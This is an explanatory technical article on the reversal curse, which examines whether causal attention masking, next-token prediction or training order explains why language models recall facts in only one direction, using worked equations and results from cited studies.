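# Causal attention masking as an explanation of one-way fact recall in language models

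## One-way recall and how a causal language model is trained

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to recall a fact from its weights in the opposite order to the one it was trained on. A language model, such as those in the GPT and Llama families, is a program that continues text by predicting what comes next, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and gave an example that later papers reuse. They invented a person, Daphne Barrington, and a work, *A Journey Through Time*, so no model could have learned of a connection between them elsewhere. They then trained existing models further on sentences that present her as the work's director. After training on sentences that put her name first, a model can often answer who Daphne Barrington is, but it does not name her when asked who directed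 *A Journey Through Time*.

Berglund and colleagues count this as a failure only if the model, given the description, assigns the correct name no higher probability than a random name. They compare probabilities because a model that outputs the wrong name might still slightly favour the right one. The model must also succeed in the forward direction, since a model that never learned the fact would fail in both directions for reasons unrelated to order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser definition, which requires only that the model handle the first order well and have difficulty with the second. A model that answers a fifth of its reverse questions correctly has the curse under this definition but not under the stricter one.

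From here on, the subject, A, is the entity that comes first in the training sentence, and the object, B, is the one that comes second. They keep these letters whatever their role in a later question. A forward query gives A and asks for B, and a reverse query gives B and asks for A. The usual slogan, "A is B", is only shorthand, because many true sentences of that form cannot be reversed ("the lake is frozen"). Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, treat the slogan as schematic and ask whether a model can answer a sensible reverse question whose answer follows from the fact.

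### Tokens, attention and the causal mask

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and the vocabulary, the set of all possible tokens, is fixed before training begins. Each token in a text has a numbered position. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the first transformer, the design behind most current language models), and combines it with information about the token's position. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), had to add this information explicitly because nothing else in their design represented word order.

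The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from one position to another. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes for the Llama models. One word in a text can therefore affect what the model computes at another only through attention.

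It works as a kind of look-up. From the vector at each position the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the keys as addresses and the values as contents, with the query as the request. To update a given position, the layer multiplies that position's query with the key of every position to get a score for each, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one (the function for this is the softmax), and takes the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once:

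$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V are matrices of the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. M is the causal mask, which lets each position attend to itself and to earlier positions, but never to later ones. It is a square matrix with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it might attend to. Its entries are 0 on and below the diagonal, which leaves those scores unchanged, and minus infinity above the diagonal, which makes the resulting weights exactly zero.

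The grid below shows the Barrington sentence shortened to four words, as if each word were one token. The last column is for the training objective, which comes next.

| Attending position | Daphne | Barrington | directed | Journey | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Daphne | yes | no | no | no | Barrington |
| 2. Barrington | yes | yes | no | no | directed |
| 3. directed | yes | yes | yes | no | Journey |
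| 4. Journey | yes | yes | yes | yes | whatever follows |

Every layer applies the same grid, so adding layers does not give a position access to later words. The top layer's output at "Barrington" therefore depends only on the first two words.

Two-way attention, which papers often call bidirectional attention, drops this rule, so a position can draw on tokens on both sides. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents it as the ordinary algorithm without the causal mask. The best-known model that uses it is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built from the same transformer parts.

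### Next-token prediction and the gradient step

GPT and Llama models learn by next-token prediction: at every position the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and training scores it on the token that actually follows. The score, which training tries to make small, is the loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If the model gives "Journey" a probability of 0.01 after "Daphne Barrington directed", that term of the loss is about 4.6. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. A prediction target is a token that the model is trained to predict from a given context, and the context is part of the definition. Training the model to predict "Journey" after "Daphne Barrington directed" is different from training it to predict "Daphne" after a mention of the film.

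The model makes all these predictions in a single pass over the text, which makes training on huge corpora practical but also requires the mask. Without it, position 3 could attend to position 4 and copy the token it is supposed to predict. Devlin and colleagues note that in a multi-layer model with two-way attention, each word could indirectly "see itself", which would make predicting it trivial. Removing the causal mask from a GPT-style model without changing the targets would therefore let it copy the answers instead of learning to predict them.

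Devlin and colleagues also changed the targets. They picked 15% of the tokens in each text at random and trained the model to restore them from the words on either side. They blanked most of the picked tokens, meaning they replaced them with a placeholder. Because placeholders never appear in real use, they left one in ten of the picked tokens unchanged and replaced another one in ten with a random token. Masked diffusion models, a newer family, also combine two-way attention with blanked tokens, but the share of blanked tokens varies from none to all, so the model can write a text by starting with every token blanked and filling them in step by step.

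Devlin and colleagues note that their smaller BERT has nearly the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT of the time, apart from the attention masking. But the two models were also trained on different prediction targets, so if only one of them shows the reversal curse, the difference in masking may or may not be the reason.

Training then changes the weights. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

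$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where η is a small step size. At the output the effect is easy to picture. The step pushes up the score of the target token, the more so the less probable the model had made it, and pushes down the scores of the competitors.

What does such a step leave behind? Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, review a result that makes this quite concrete for a linear layer, meaning one that multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W. Each gradient step adds to the matrix the product of two vectors, the input at that moment and an error signal e, which is the direction in which the layer's output should have moved. After N steps:

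$$W = W_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n^{\top} e_n$$

Given a new input, the layer returns its original response plus all the corrections from training, each weighted by how closely the new input resembles the training input paired with it. These pairs have a direction, because the training input acts as the trigger and the correction as the content. Relatedly, Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it depends on the probabilities of B given A, and not on any later need to produce A from B.

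### Feed-forward layers as key-value memory

The explanation that blames the mask speaks of a missing key: training on "A is B", so it goes, never creates an entry that B could trigger. That way of talking comes from work on the feed-forward layers. Leaving out minor terms, such a layer computes

$$FF(x) = f(x K^{\top})\, V$$

with two matrices of weights, K and V, and a simple function f that, in the common version, sets negative numbers to zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read each row of K as a key, a pattern that the layer checks the current vector against, and the matching row of V as a value, the content that the layer adds when the pattern is present. A book index works similarly, in a comparison that Gershman and colleagues use: the entry helps the reader find the page, and the page holds the information. On this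 picture the Barrington fact would be a key that responds to "Daphne Barrington directed" and a value that makes "Journey" more probable.

Geva and colleagues tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and another to phrases saying that something is part of a group. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most matched the actual next token of its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, which is thousands of times better than chance. In the lower layers, the agreement was close to zero. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in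 at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it.

So "the key for a fact" is probably a large simplification. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses it, and fairly introduces it as "one interpretation". It is good enough to state the argument about the mask, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the model stores what it knows about Daphne Barrington in a single place.

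Attention also has keys and values, but they differ from the memory keys and values in the feed-forward layers. The model computes attention keys from the current text and does not keep them afterward, while memory keys are rows of a weight matrix that stay fixed after training. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) makes the same distinction between attention's context-dependent keys and a fixed, trainable set. The causal mask applies only to attention keys, and the feed-forward layers have no mask. Anyone who claims that the mask prevents a memory key from forming therefore needs to explain how restricting attention keys affects memory keys.

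### Recall from weights, and two meanings of "mask"

A language model can name the director of *A Journey Through Time* when the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this kind of reversal on four sizes of GPT-3, giving each model three worked examples and the fact in one order before asking for it in the other. Accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight conditions and 96.67% in the eighth. Here the model can use attention to retrieve the name from a few words earlier in the prompt. The reversal curse concerns only recall from weights, where the fact is absent from the prompt and the answer has to come from what training stored in the parameters.

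The GPT-3 models reversed those facts almost perfectly with a causal mask in place. In a bare reverse query, the position that has to produce the answer also comes last, so it can attend to the whole question. If the mask causes one-way recall, it must therefore do so mainly during training, by affecting what the gradient steps store in the weights.

This literature uses "mask" for two unrelated things. The causal mask restricts which positions attention may draw on, while a "masked token" is a word hidden so that the model has to restore it. Devlin and colleagues use both senses in one paper. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) combines them in one model, which keeps its causal mask and trains on examples that give a sentence first with some words blanked and then in full. A reader who confuses the two senses will get the experiment backwards. It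 is safer to keep "causal mask" for the attention rule and to write "blanked token" where the papers write "masked token".

In the standard explanation, Lv and colleagues point to the causal mask, next-token prediction, and data in which A usually comes before B. They conclude that a model trained this way learns the probability of B given A but is not guaranteed to learn the probability of A given B. Each condition could matter on its own or only together with the others. GPT-style training on a one-way fact combines all three, so its results don't show whether the causal mask by itself produces one-way recall.

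## The masking argument, position by position

In Lv and colleagues' explanation, the model learns to make B probable given A, "with no guarantee for accurately estimating p(a|b)". This is a much weaker claim than saying that the mask makes reverse recall impossible. When they restate the hypothesis later in the paper, they attribute the problem to next-token prediction and no longer mention the mask.

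We can settle a good deal without an experiment by working out what training does at each position of a sentence.

### Four predictions from one sentence

The example here is the training sentence "A r B .", where r stands for the relation ("directed") and each symbol is one token. Other text may come before it. The table below follows from the loss formula and the causal mask alone, not from an experiment.

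| Position | What it can read | What it must predict | What the gradient step strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| end of the earlier text | earlier text | A | earlier text → A |
| A | earlier text, A | r | A → r |
| r | earlier text, A, r | B | A r → B |
| B | earlier text, A, r, B | full stop | A r B → full stop |

With c for the earlier text, the loss for the sentence is

$$L = -\log p(A \mid c) - \log p(r \mid c, A) - \log p(B \mid c, A, r) - \log p(\text{.} \mid c, A, r, B)$$

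The model learns the fact from the term for B. At the position of r, it can use both the subject and the relation to predict B, and the gradient step raises the score of B in that context. A forward query later relies on this forward association.

The other terms teach the model different things. At A, it must predict the relation, so it learns that Daphne Barrington is a director. At B, it must predict the full stop, so it mostly learns where sentences end. The model also had to predict A itself, at the end of the earlier text. If that text was a list of film directors, the model learns that her name appears in such lists, and if the sentence opened the document, it learns only how often documents open with her name. The context doesn't contain B in either case.

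Real names usually take several tokens, which complicates the table slightly. If "Daphne" and "Barrington" are one token each, the model predicts "Daphne" from the earlier text and "Barrington" from "Daphne". To answer the reverse query, it has to produce "Daphne" after a question about the film, and then "Barrington" after "Daphne". Forward training has already trained it on the second step, so it probably lacks only the step from the film to the first token of the name. This too is an inference from the loss, and nobody has measured it for this sentence.

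Names of several tokens are also a problem for the most obvious repair, which is to train on text with every token in reverse order. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Factorization Curse* that this would probably not help. It teaches the model to write "Barrington" and then "Daphne", but the answer to a reverse query needs the name in its normal order. The reversal would have to move whole names and keep the tokens within each name in order.

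### Which word the mask hides

The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. When subject A comes before object B, B's tokens can therefore attend to A's in every layer, but A's tokens cannot attend to B's.

B's access to A does nothing for the reverse direction. The vector at B's position can draw on A, r and B, and might in principle represent something like "this film, by that director". But the model uses that vector to predict a full stop, and the director's identity hardly changes the probability of a full stop. Storing a link from B to A in the weights would therefore barely reduce the loss. A is also already in the context, so attention can retrieve it whenever a later prediction depends on it.

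At test time, a reverse query contains B but not A, so the vector at B's position comes from the question alone. Any information that attention carried over from A during training came from the training text, which the query does not include.

The true half of the slogan, that A cannot attend to B, explains less than it seems to. Even if A could attend to B during training, the model would still not have to predict A using B as evidence, because attending to a word is different from having to predict one. No term in the loss trains the model to predict A from B, so that direction goes untrained. The mask contributes by determining which words can serve as evidence for each prediction.

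In a longer document, the text might go on to say "Barrington was born in Leeds." Her name is now a target again, this time with B in the context. This probably does little to train the reverse direction, because the earlier mention of her name is also in the context, and copying it lowers the loss without any help from B. Language models are very good at using names in the prompt, as Berglund and colleagues found when GPT-3 reversed facts given in its prompt. How much such a document teaches about going from B to A is an open question, but counting the sentences in which A follows B would overstate it.

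### The probability of B given A, and of A given B

The argument depends on the difference between two easily confused probabilities. Suppose A is the director Daphne Barrington and B is her film *A Journey Through Time*. If she made four films and the text mentions them equally often, the probability of B given A is one quarter, but the probability of A given B is one.

Probability theory ties the two together. Kitouni and colleagues show this with a text of two tokens, whose joint probability splits up in two ways:

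$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_1) = p(x_1 \mid x_2)\,p(x_2)$$

For a single coherent distribution, both products must equal the same number. Next-token prediction trains only the factors in the left-to-right product. A network can get those factors right and still get the others wrong, because it computes each conditional probability in a separate pass from a different context, and nothing in its construction forces the results to agree.

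A made-up case shows how far apart they can drift. Imagine 1,000 directors who made one film each, and a training text that states every fact once, director first. A model could learn all of them perfectly, so that after "A directed" it gives the right film a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule the probability of the director given the film should then be

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{1 \times 0.001}{0.001} = 1$$

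The same network, given the film, might still assign equal probability to each of the 1,000 directors. Its loss on the reverse query would then be about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), but training on the forward direction would not correct this, because the loss on every forward prediction of a film would already be zero.

In one sense, such a model has all the information it needs to name the director from the film's title. A program outside the model could recover Barrington from purely forward knowledge by putting each of the 1,000 names before "directed" and picking the one that makes *A Journey Through Time* the most probable continuation. A single pass that starts from the title does not carry out this search, and next-token prediction on director-first sentences never rewards anything like it. So it is a little misleading to say that the model doesn't "have" the fact, since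 the fact is stored under the director's name.

Kitouni and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure they call the factorization curse, in which a model may predict tokens well in the order it trained on but poorly in another order. The four tokens of "A r B ." can be predicted in 24 orders, and ordinary training covers one of them. Their practical example is a database of footballers in which each name comes before the player's statistics. A model may memorise it completely and still invent an answer when a user asks which player has a given nationality and position, because it was never trained to predict a name from attributes.

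This asymmetry does not mean the objective is flawed. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that a loss treating both directions alike might teach a model trained on "John is tall" to write "tall is John". Plain text does not indicate which sentences can be reversed.

### What the forward step does to B

The claim that B's representation never learns a key back to A, common among people who favor the key-value picture, needs two corrections.

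Training does create keys that B can trigger, but it does not create an entry that pairs B with A. The model makes a prediction at B's position as it does at any other, and the gradient step there pairs a pattern that includes B with whatever follows B, in this case a full stop. In the formula that Gershman and colleagues review, each step adds the product of an input and an error signal. The step that stores the fact has an input built from "A r" and an error signal that points towards B. The reverse entry would need an input built from B and an error signal that points towards A, and the sentence "A r B ." supplies no such pair. The causal mask acts only on attention, but it can affect what the feed-forward layers store because it limits which vectors arrive there together with a given target.

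"B's representation" is also ambiguous, because a language model keeps two vectors for every token. The input vector is what the model starts from when the token appears in the text. The output vector is what it uses to score the token as a candidate for the next word: it multiplies the final vector h at the current position by the output vector of each candidate, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Writing u for the output vectors, the gradient step at the position of r does the following:

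$$u_B \leftarrow u_B + \eta\,(1 - p_B)\,h, \qquad u_v \leftarrow u_v - \eta\,p_v\,h \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

Here h is the model's summary of "A r", and p is the probability the model gave each token. The output vector of B moves towards h. The vector moves by nearly the full step if B had a probability of 0.01, and hardly moves if B had 0.99. So the forward step does change B's output vector in a way that depends on A.

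For a reverse query, though, the model uses B's input vector, which the prediction at r does not train. That vector enters the computation only at B's own position, and the mask prevents r from attending to that position, so only predictions at B and later positions train it. When the model chooses its answer to the reverse query, it scores A's output vector, which the forward step has pushed very slightly away from the summary of "A r", along with the output vectors of all other tokens except B.

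Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, gave much the same explanation in a thread about the reversal curse. He describes the fact as an entry in a one-way look-up table. The early layers recognise A in the input, working from input vectors, and the late layers produce A, working towards output vectors. For example, to recognise the name Tom Cruise, the model must detect "Cruise" with "Tom" just before it. To produce the name, it must output "Tom" and then have "Cruise" ready for the next position. These are different computations in different parameters, so a gradient that improves one need not improve the other. The argument is good, but it doesn't involve the causal mask. It would apply equally to a model with two-way attention that only ever had to predict B from A.

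Some models use one vector as both a token's input vector and its output vector. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended this practice, called weight tying, and it is still common. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 share the two vectors, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 keep them separate. In a model that shares them, the forward step also changes B's input vector. The effect need not be small. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that shared vectors end up closer to the output vectors than to the input vectors of comparable models that keep the two separate, because the output side supplies most of the gradient early in training.

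Sharing does not by itself open a way back from B to A. B's input vector has moved towards the summary of "A r", which training shaped to make B probable. For the reverse query to succeed, the later layers would have to turn this shift into a high score for A, and no term of the loss trains them to do this. However, the summary of "A r" may carry a trace of A's own vector, so a weak link could arise as a side effect. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that the weights from A to B and from B to A may be weakly related in the small models they analyse. Such a trace would be much weaker than a stored fact, but it means the forward step may not leave the reverse direction exactly as it was.

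The forward step changes how the model scores B as an answer, and perhaps how it processes B in a question, but it does not train the model to answer A when it is given B. The slogan leaves out these qualifications.

### Why the mask cannot simply come off

If we removed the causal mask to test whether it explains one-way recall, and changed nothing else, the model would still be trained to predict the next token but could now see that token in the text. It would copy the token and learn almost nothing about who directed what. A forward query has no next token to copy, so we would expect the model to fail in both directions.

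The experiment also fails with a more selective mask that lets each position attend to everything except the token it has to predict. In the first layer, r cannot attend to B, but the full stop can. In the second layer, r can attend to the full stop, whose vector now contains information about B. Devlin and colleagues warned of this indirect leak. Keeping B hidden from r in every layer requires removing B from the input, but the model is then trained on blanked tokens, which is a different objective.

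Lv and colleagues give another reason, which matters for models already trained with the mask. Llama models encode word order as the distance between the position that attends and the position it attends to. Under the mask, this distance always runs backwards or is zero. Removing the mask introduces forward distances, which were absent from the model's training and which it can't be expected to handle. Lv and colleagues get around this by treating a word three places ahead as if it were three places behind.

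Their method also replaces some of the tokens with padding and trains the model to restore them, so it changes both the attention and the prediction targets. The comparison of BERT with GPT has the same confound, which the field's terminology makes easy to overlook. Lv and colleagues describe next-token prediction as an objective under which each token attends only to its preceding context. This makes the mask part of the objective's definition, so an experiment "on training objectives" may also be an experiment on attention.

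Two-way attention doesn't guarantee the missing target either. The model is trained to produce A from B only when the blanks fall on A. If tokens are picked independently at BERT's rate of 15%, both tokens of a two-token name are picked in roughly 2% of passes, and all four tokens of a four-token name in about 0.05%. In most of the other passes where some of the name is picked, part of it stays visible, and "Daphne" is a far better clue to "Barrington" than any film. This is one of two reasons Kitouni and colleagues give for expecting BERT-style training at a fixed rate to do poorly on reversal despite its two-way attention. The other is that a model trained to restore a fixed share of the tokens may perform badly when the share is different at test time.

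One way to separate the two factors is to give a model two-way attention and blank r or B but never A. A's position can then attend to B during training, but the model never has to produce A. Another way is to keep the causal mask and arrange the text so that A is a target after B. Coda-Forno and colleagues do this with examples that contain a copy of the sentence with A blanked, a separator, and then the full sentence.

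| Position | What it can read | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|
| separator | blank, r, B | A |
| A (second copy) | blank, r, B, separator, A | r |
| r (second copy) | everything up to r | B, which is already in view |

The mask is unchanged and the model still predicts the next token, but the loss now includes a term for A given B, which the plain sentence could not provide. The forward prediction is now trivial in this example because the model can copy B, so the training data must also include the facts in other forms if the model is to learn them forwards.

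### Three versions of the claim

"The causal mask causes the reversal curse" can mean at least three things, and they make different predictions.

The mask-alone claim is that a model with a causal mask cannot learn the reverse direction, whatever it has to predict. Taken literally, this is false. If the model trains on the sentence "*A Journey Through Time* was directed by Daphne Barrington", the director is an ordinary next-token target with the film in its context, and the mask doesn't prevent the model from learning to predict it. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's thread made a similar point: the flow runs one way only because the designers set it up that way, and predicting earlier tokens is as legitimate a task as predicting later ones. Another replied that training on reversed text doesn't address the interesting question, which is whether a model can get from one order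 to the other on its own. That objection is fair, so the mask-alone claim is worth testing only if it is limited to facts that the source text states in one order.

The joint claim is that the mask and next-token prediction together leave the reverse direction untrained when A always comes first. The table of positions shows this, and it is the most natural reading of Lv and colleagues. A model might still learn the reverse direction by generalising from other facts, but that has to be tested by experiment. The joint claim also leaves open whether two-way attention would have a separate benefit, for instance by letting A's vector include information about B.

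The ordering claim holds that the mask matters only because it determines which contexts precede which targets. If so, two models trained on the same pairs of context and target, one with the mask and one without, should do equally well at reversal. Kitouni and colleagues are close to this view, since they attribute the failure to how the objective divides a text into context and prediction. So are Zhu and colleagues, who suggest that a model may need training sequences in which B follows A before it can predict B from A.

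The entries below show whether each claim predicts success on reverse queries. These predictions are deduced from the claims as stated here and are not experimental results.

| Training set-up | Mask-alone claim | Joint claim | Ordering claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, A always first, next-token prediction | fails | fails | fails |
| Causal mask, with B placed ahead of A so that A is a target | fails | works | works |
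| Two-way attention, A never a target | works | open | fails |
| Two-way attention, A blanked and restored from B | works | works | works |

Comparing a GPT-style model with a BERT-style model tests only the top and bottom rows, where all three claims agree. The result therefore cannot favour one claim over the others, however large the difference between the models. Results for the two middle rows can distinguish between the claims.

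Jeon and colleagues raise a difficulty specific to the ordering claim. In a model with two-way attention, "A given B" covers two arrangements. In training, the model restores A in "[blank] is B", with the evidence to the right of the gap. The reverse query is "B is [blank]", with the evidence to the left. Training on one arrangement need not carry over to the other, and Jeon and colleagues argue that the training objective alone can't explain why it does. They look for the explanation in how the model stores what one token implies about another, separately from the tokens' positions. If they are right, a list of contexts and targets is not quite enough to predict which models will reverse a fact, and the ordering claim needs a further assumption about which contexts the model treats as alike.

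## What ordinary models do, and what their internals show

Berglund and colleagues designed their experiments to make it as easy as they could for models to generalise from director-first sentences to the reverse query, but the models failed almost completely. Those sentences never train the reverse query directly, though a large model might have generalised from the many other facts that its pretraining text states in both orders.

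### Fine-tuning on invented people

They used GPT-4 to write fictional names and descriptions, and sorted these into sets of 30 facts. One set always put the name first and another always put the description first. The remaining set appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could pick up the general pattern that such facts can be turned round. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order, this came to 3,600 short documents. Berglund and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they continued the training of an existing model on this new text, and queried it in wordings that the training data did not contain. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave the exact answer this often:

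| Order in the training text | Query in the same order | Query in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is partly due to the scoring method, because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. The scoring method doesn't explain the zeros. Picking at random among the 30 correct names would have scored 3.3%.

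In a stricter test, Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. They did this for the name-first facts, with three training runs at each of four model sizes. The table averages the three runs at each size and gives their smallest p-value.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Correct name | Random name | Smallest p-value (t-test) |
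|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.84 | −10.32 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.56 | −9.98 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.39 | −9.62 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −13.61 | −13.41 | 0.62 |

A log-probability of −10.5 is about one chance in 36,000. The bottom row is lower because one of its three runs gave both names a much smaller probability. The results show no sign of a link from the description to the right name. The wrong name gets a slightly higher probability in 11 of the 12 runs, but this may well be noise, since no single run reaches statistical significance and all twelve use the same 30 facts.

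Berglund and colleagues then swept learning rates and batch sizes, repeated the experiment on Llama-7b, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. Reverse accuracy stayed at or near zero throughout. They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns only a set of input vectors placed before the text. After training on 30 wordings of a single fact about Daphne Barrington, Llama-7b handled new wordings in the same order well. In the opposite order, it assigned her name no higher a probability after her own description than after somebody else's.

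Berglund and colleagues also ran an experiment without names and descriptions. They fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer particular questions, phrased either as "Answer [question] with [answer]" or as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". To help the models, they added 1,000 worked question-and-answer pairs, and they tested on 100 questions for which the models had seen only the instruction. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. So the effect doesn't depend on the word "is" or on people's names.

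The joint claim allows that a model could generalise from other facts, so the facts that appeared in both orders matter. The models in these experiments did not generalise from them. Thirty facts are few, but pretraining had presumably supplied far more.

### Real people, and models of 2025 and 2026

To test real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they reversed the question and asked for the child of, say, Mary Lee Pfeiffer (Tom Cruise), GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the pairs. A pair counted as a success if any of ten attempts was right, and a chart in the same paper shows 28% for GPT-4. The 33% should be compared with 100% rather than 79%, because the pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already named.

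Part of this gap might have come from training models not to reveal information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues also tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found that they too were much better at naming the parent. They still call the result tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. Besides order, the two questions differ in that one starts from a famous name and the other from an obscure one.

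Those scores date from 2023. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They call the entity that comes first in the source text the subject, so their direct and reverse questions correspond to forward and reverse queries. To separate ignorance from failed recall, they checked whether a model could supply the object when given the Wikipedia passage up to where the object appears. On the facts for which GPT-5 passed this test, it answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones when it had to answer without reasoning first. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

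A nine-point gap is much less severe than the near-total failure on invented facts, but it does not show that newer models have learned to generalise across orders. Facts from Wikipedia appear all over the web, so the models' training data included many of them both ways. Calderon and colleagues had no access to that data and could not check which facts appeared in both orders.

The old result still holds when experimenters control the order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), the baseline is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on 100 invented pairings of husband and wife, or of parent and child, in one direction only. Its accuracy on the reverse questions stays at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) compares relations that have a separate inverse, such as parent and child, with symmetric relations,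 where the same words work both ways. Reverse accuracy was far below forward accuracy for both kinds, and by similar amounts. This suggests that models don't fail because they can't work out the inverse relation, since symmetric relations should then be easier.

When Calderon and colleagues also put their questions in multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no longer harder than the direct ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse version, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

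That conclusion does not follow, because a multiple-choice question puts the right name in the prompt, next to three wrong ones. A model can start from each name, recall forwards what that person did, and choose the name that fits the question. An outside program could run the same search over a thousand directors instead of four names, and it needs only forward associations. Calderon and colleagues also found that GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 points to 2 when the model could reason before answering, but this does not establish their conclusion either. They believe that reasoning helps the model retrieve what it has stored. The model might equally be producing candidate names and checking each of them forwards, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which is happening.

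### The same facts, given in the prompt

GPT-3 reversed the invented facts almost perfectly when the prompt contained them. But that test gave the model one fact at a time, while fine-tuning used thousands of documents, so the two were not quite comparable. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on the same data. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the dataset of Berglund and colleagues or put the entire dataset in the model's prompt. They then scored four celebrity names as continuations of a description, without listing the names in the question. The model was nearly always right with the dataset in its prompt and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning.

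Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so training on the facts made it worse. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had been targets during training, whatever the description. This is expected from the gradient step, which raises a name's score as an answer if the name follows a description somewhere in the data, but not if it only ever opens a sentence. A score of zero on a test like this is therefore poor evidence about whether a faint link exists between the description and the right name, because a general preference for other names would hide it. Berglund and colleagues' probability comparison is better evidence, although such a preference could have affected it too.

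The mask was in place in both conditions, so it does not stop a model from computing a reversal when the model can attend to A. The failure after fine-tuning must come from what the weights store, or from what a query that starts from B can retrieve from them.

Not every causal model can reliably reverse a relation stated in its prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) includes a test in which one sentence states who is whose father and the model must complete a second sentence that reverses the relation. GPT-2, trained on web text, strongly preferred the wrong name, while the larger and later Mistral-7B handled the task. The three worked examples in GPT-3's prompts may be part of why even its smallest version succeeded. But Zhu and colleagues found no reversal curse in the prompt even for small transformers that they trained on synthetic data, so size can't fully explain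 the difference either.

Models also have trouble with unfamiliar words. Lampinen and colleagues tested 100 comparisons of the form "femp are more dangerous than glon", and putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning there. When they replaced the celebrity names in the original dataset with nonsense, accuracy with the facts in the prompt dropped considerably.

Lampinen and colleagues' richest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with real-world structure but invented words. Fine-tuning alone produced reversals at a rate above chance on this dataset, which gives the opposing view some support. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts help. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may link eagles back to birds because another sentence mentions that eagles have wings. If so, the model found the answer by a different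 forward route rather than by reversing the original sentence. Isolated facts about Daphne Barrington offer no such route, so they test the masking argument more cleanly, but they are probably a worse guide to how often the problem matters in practice.

### Which training passages raise the answer

All of these studies measure a model's outputs. Influence functions are instead used to estimate which training passages made a given output more likely. They estimate, without retraining the model, how much the probability of a particular completion would change if the training data had contained one more copy of a passage. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied this method to pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

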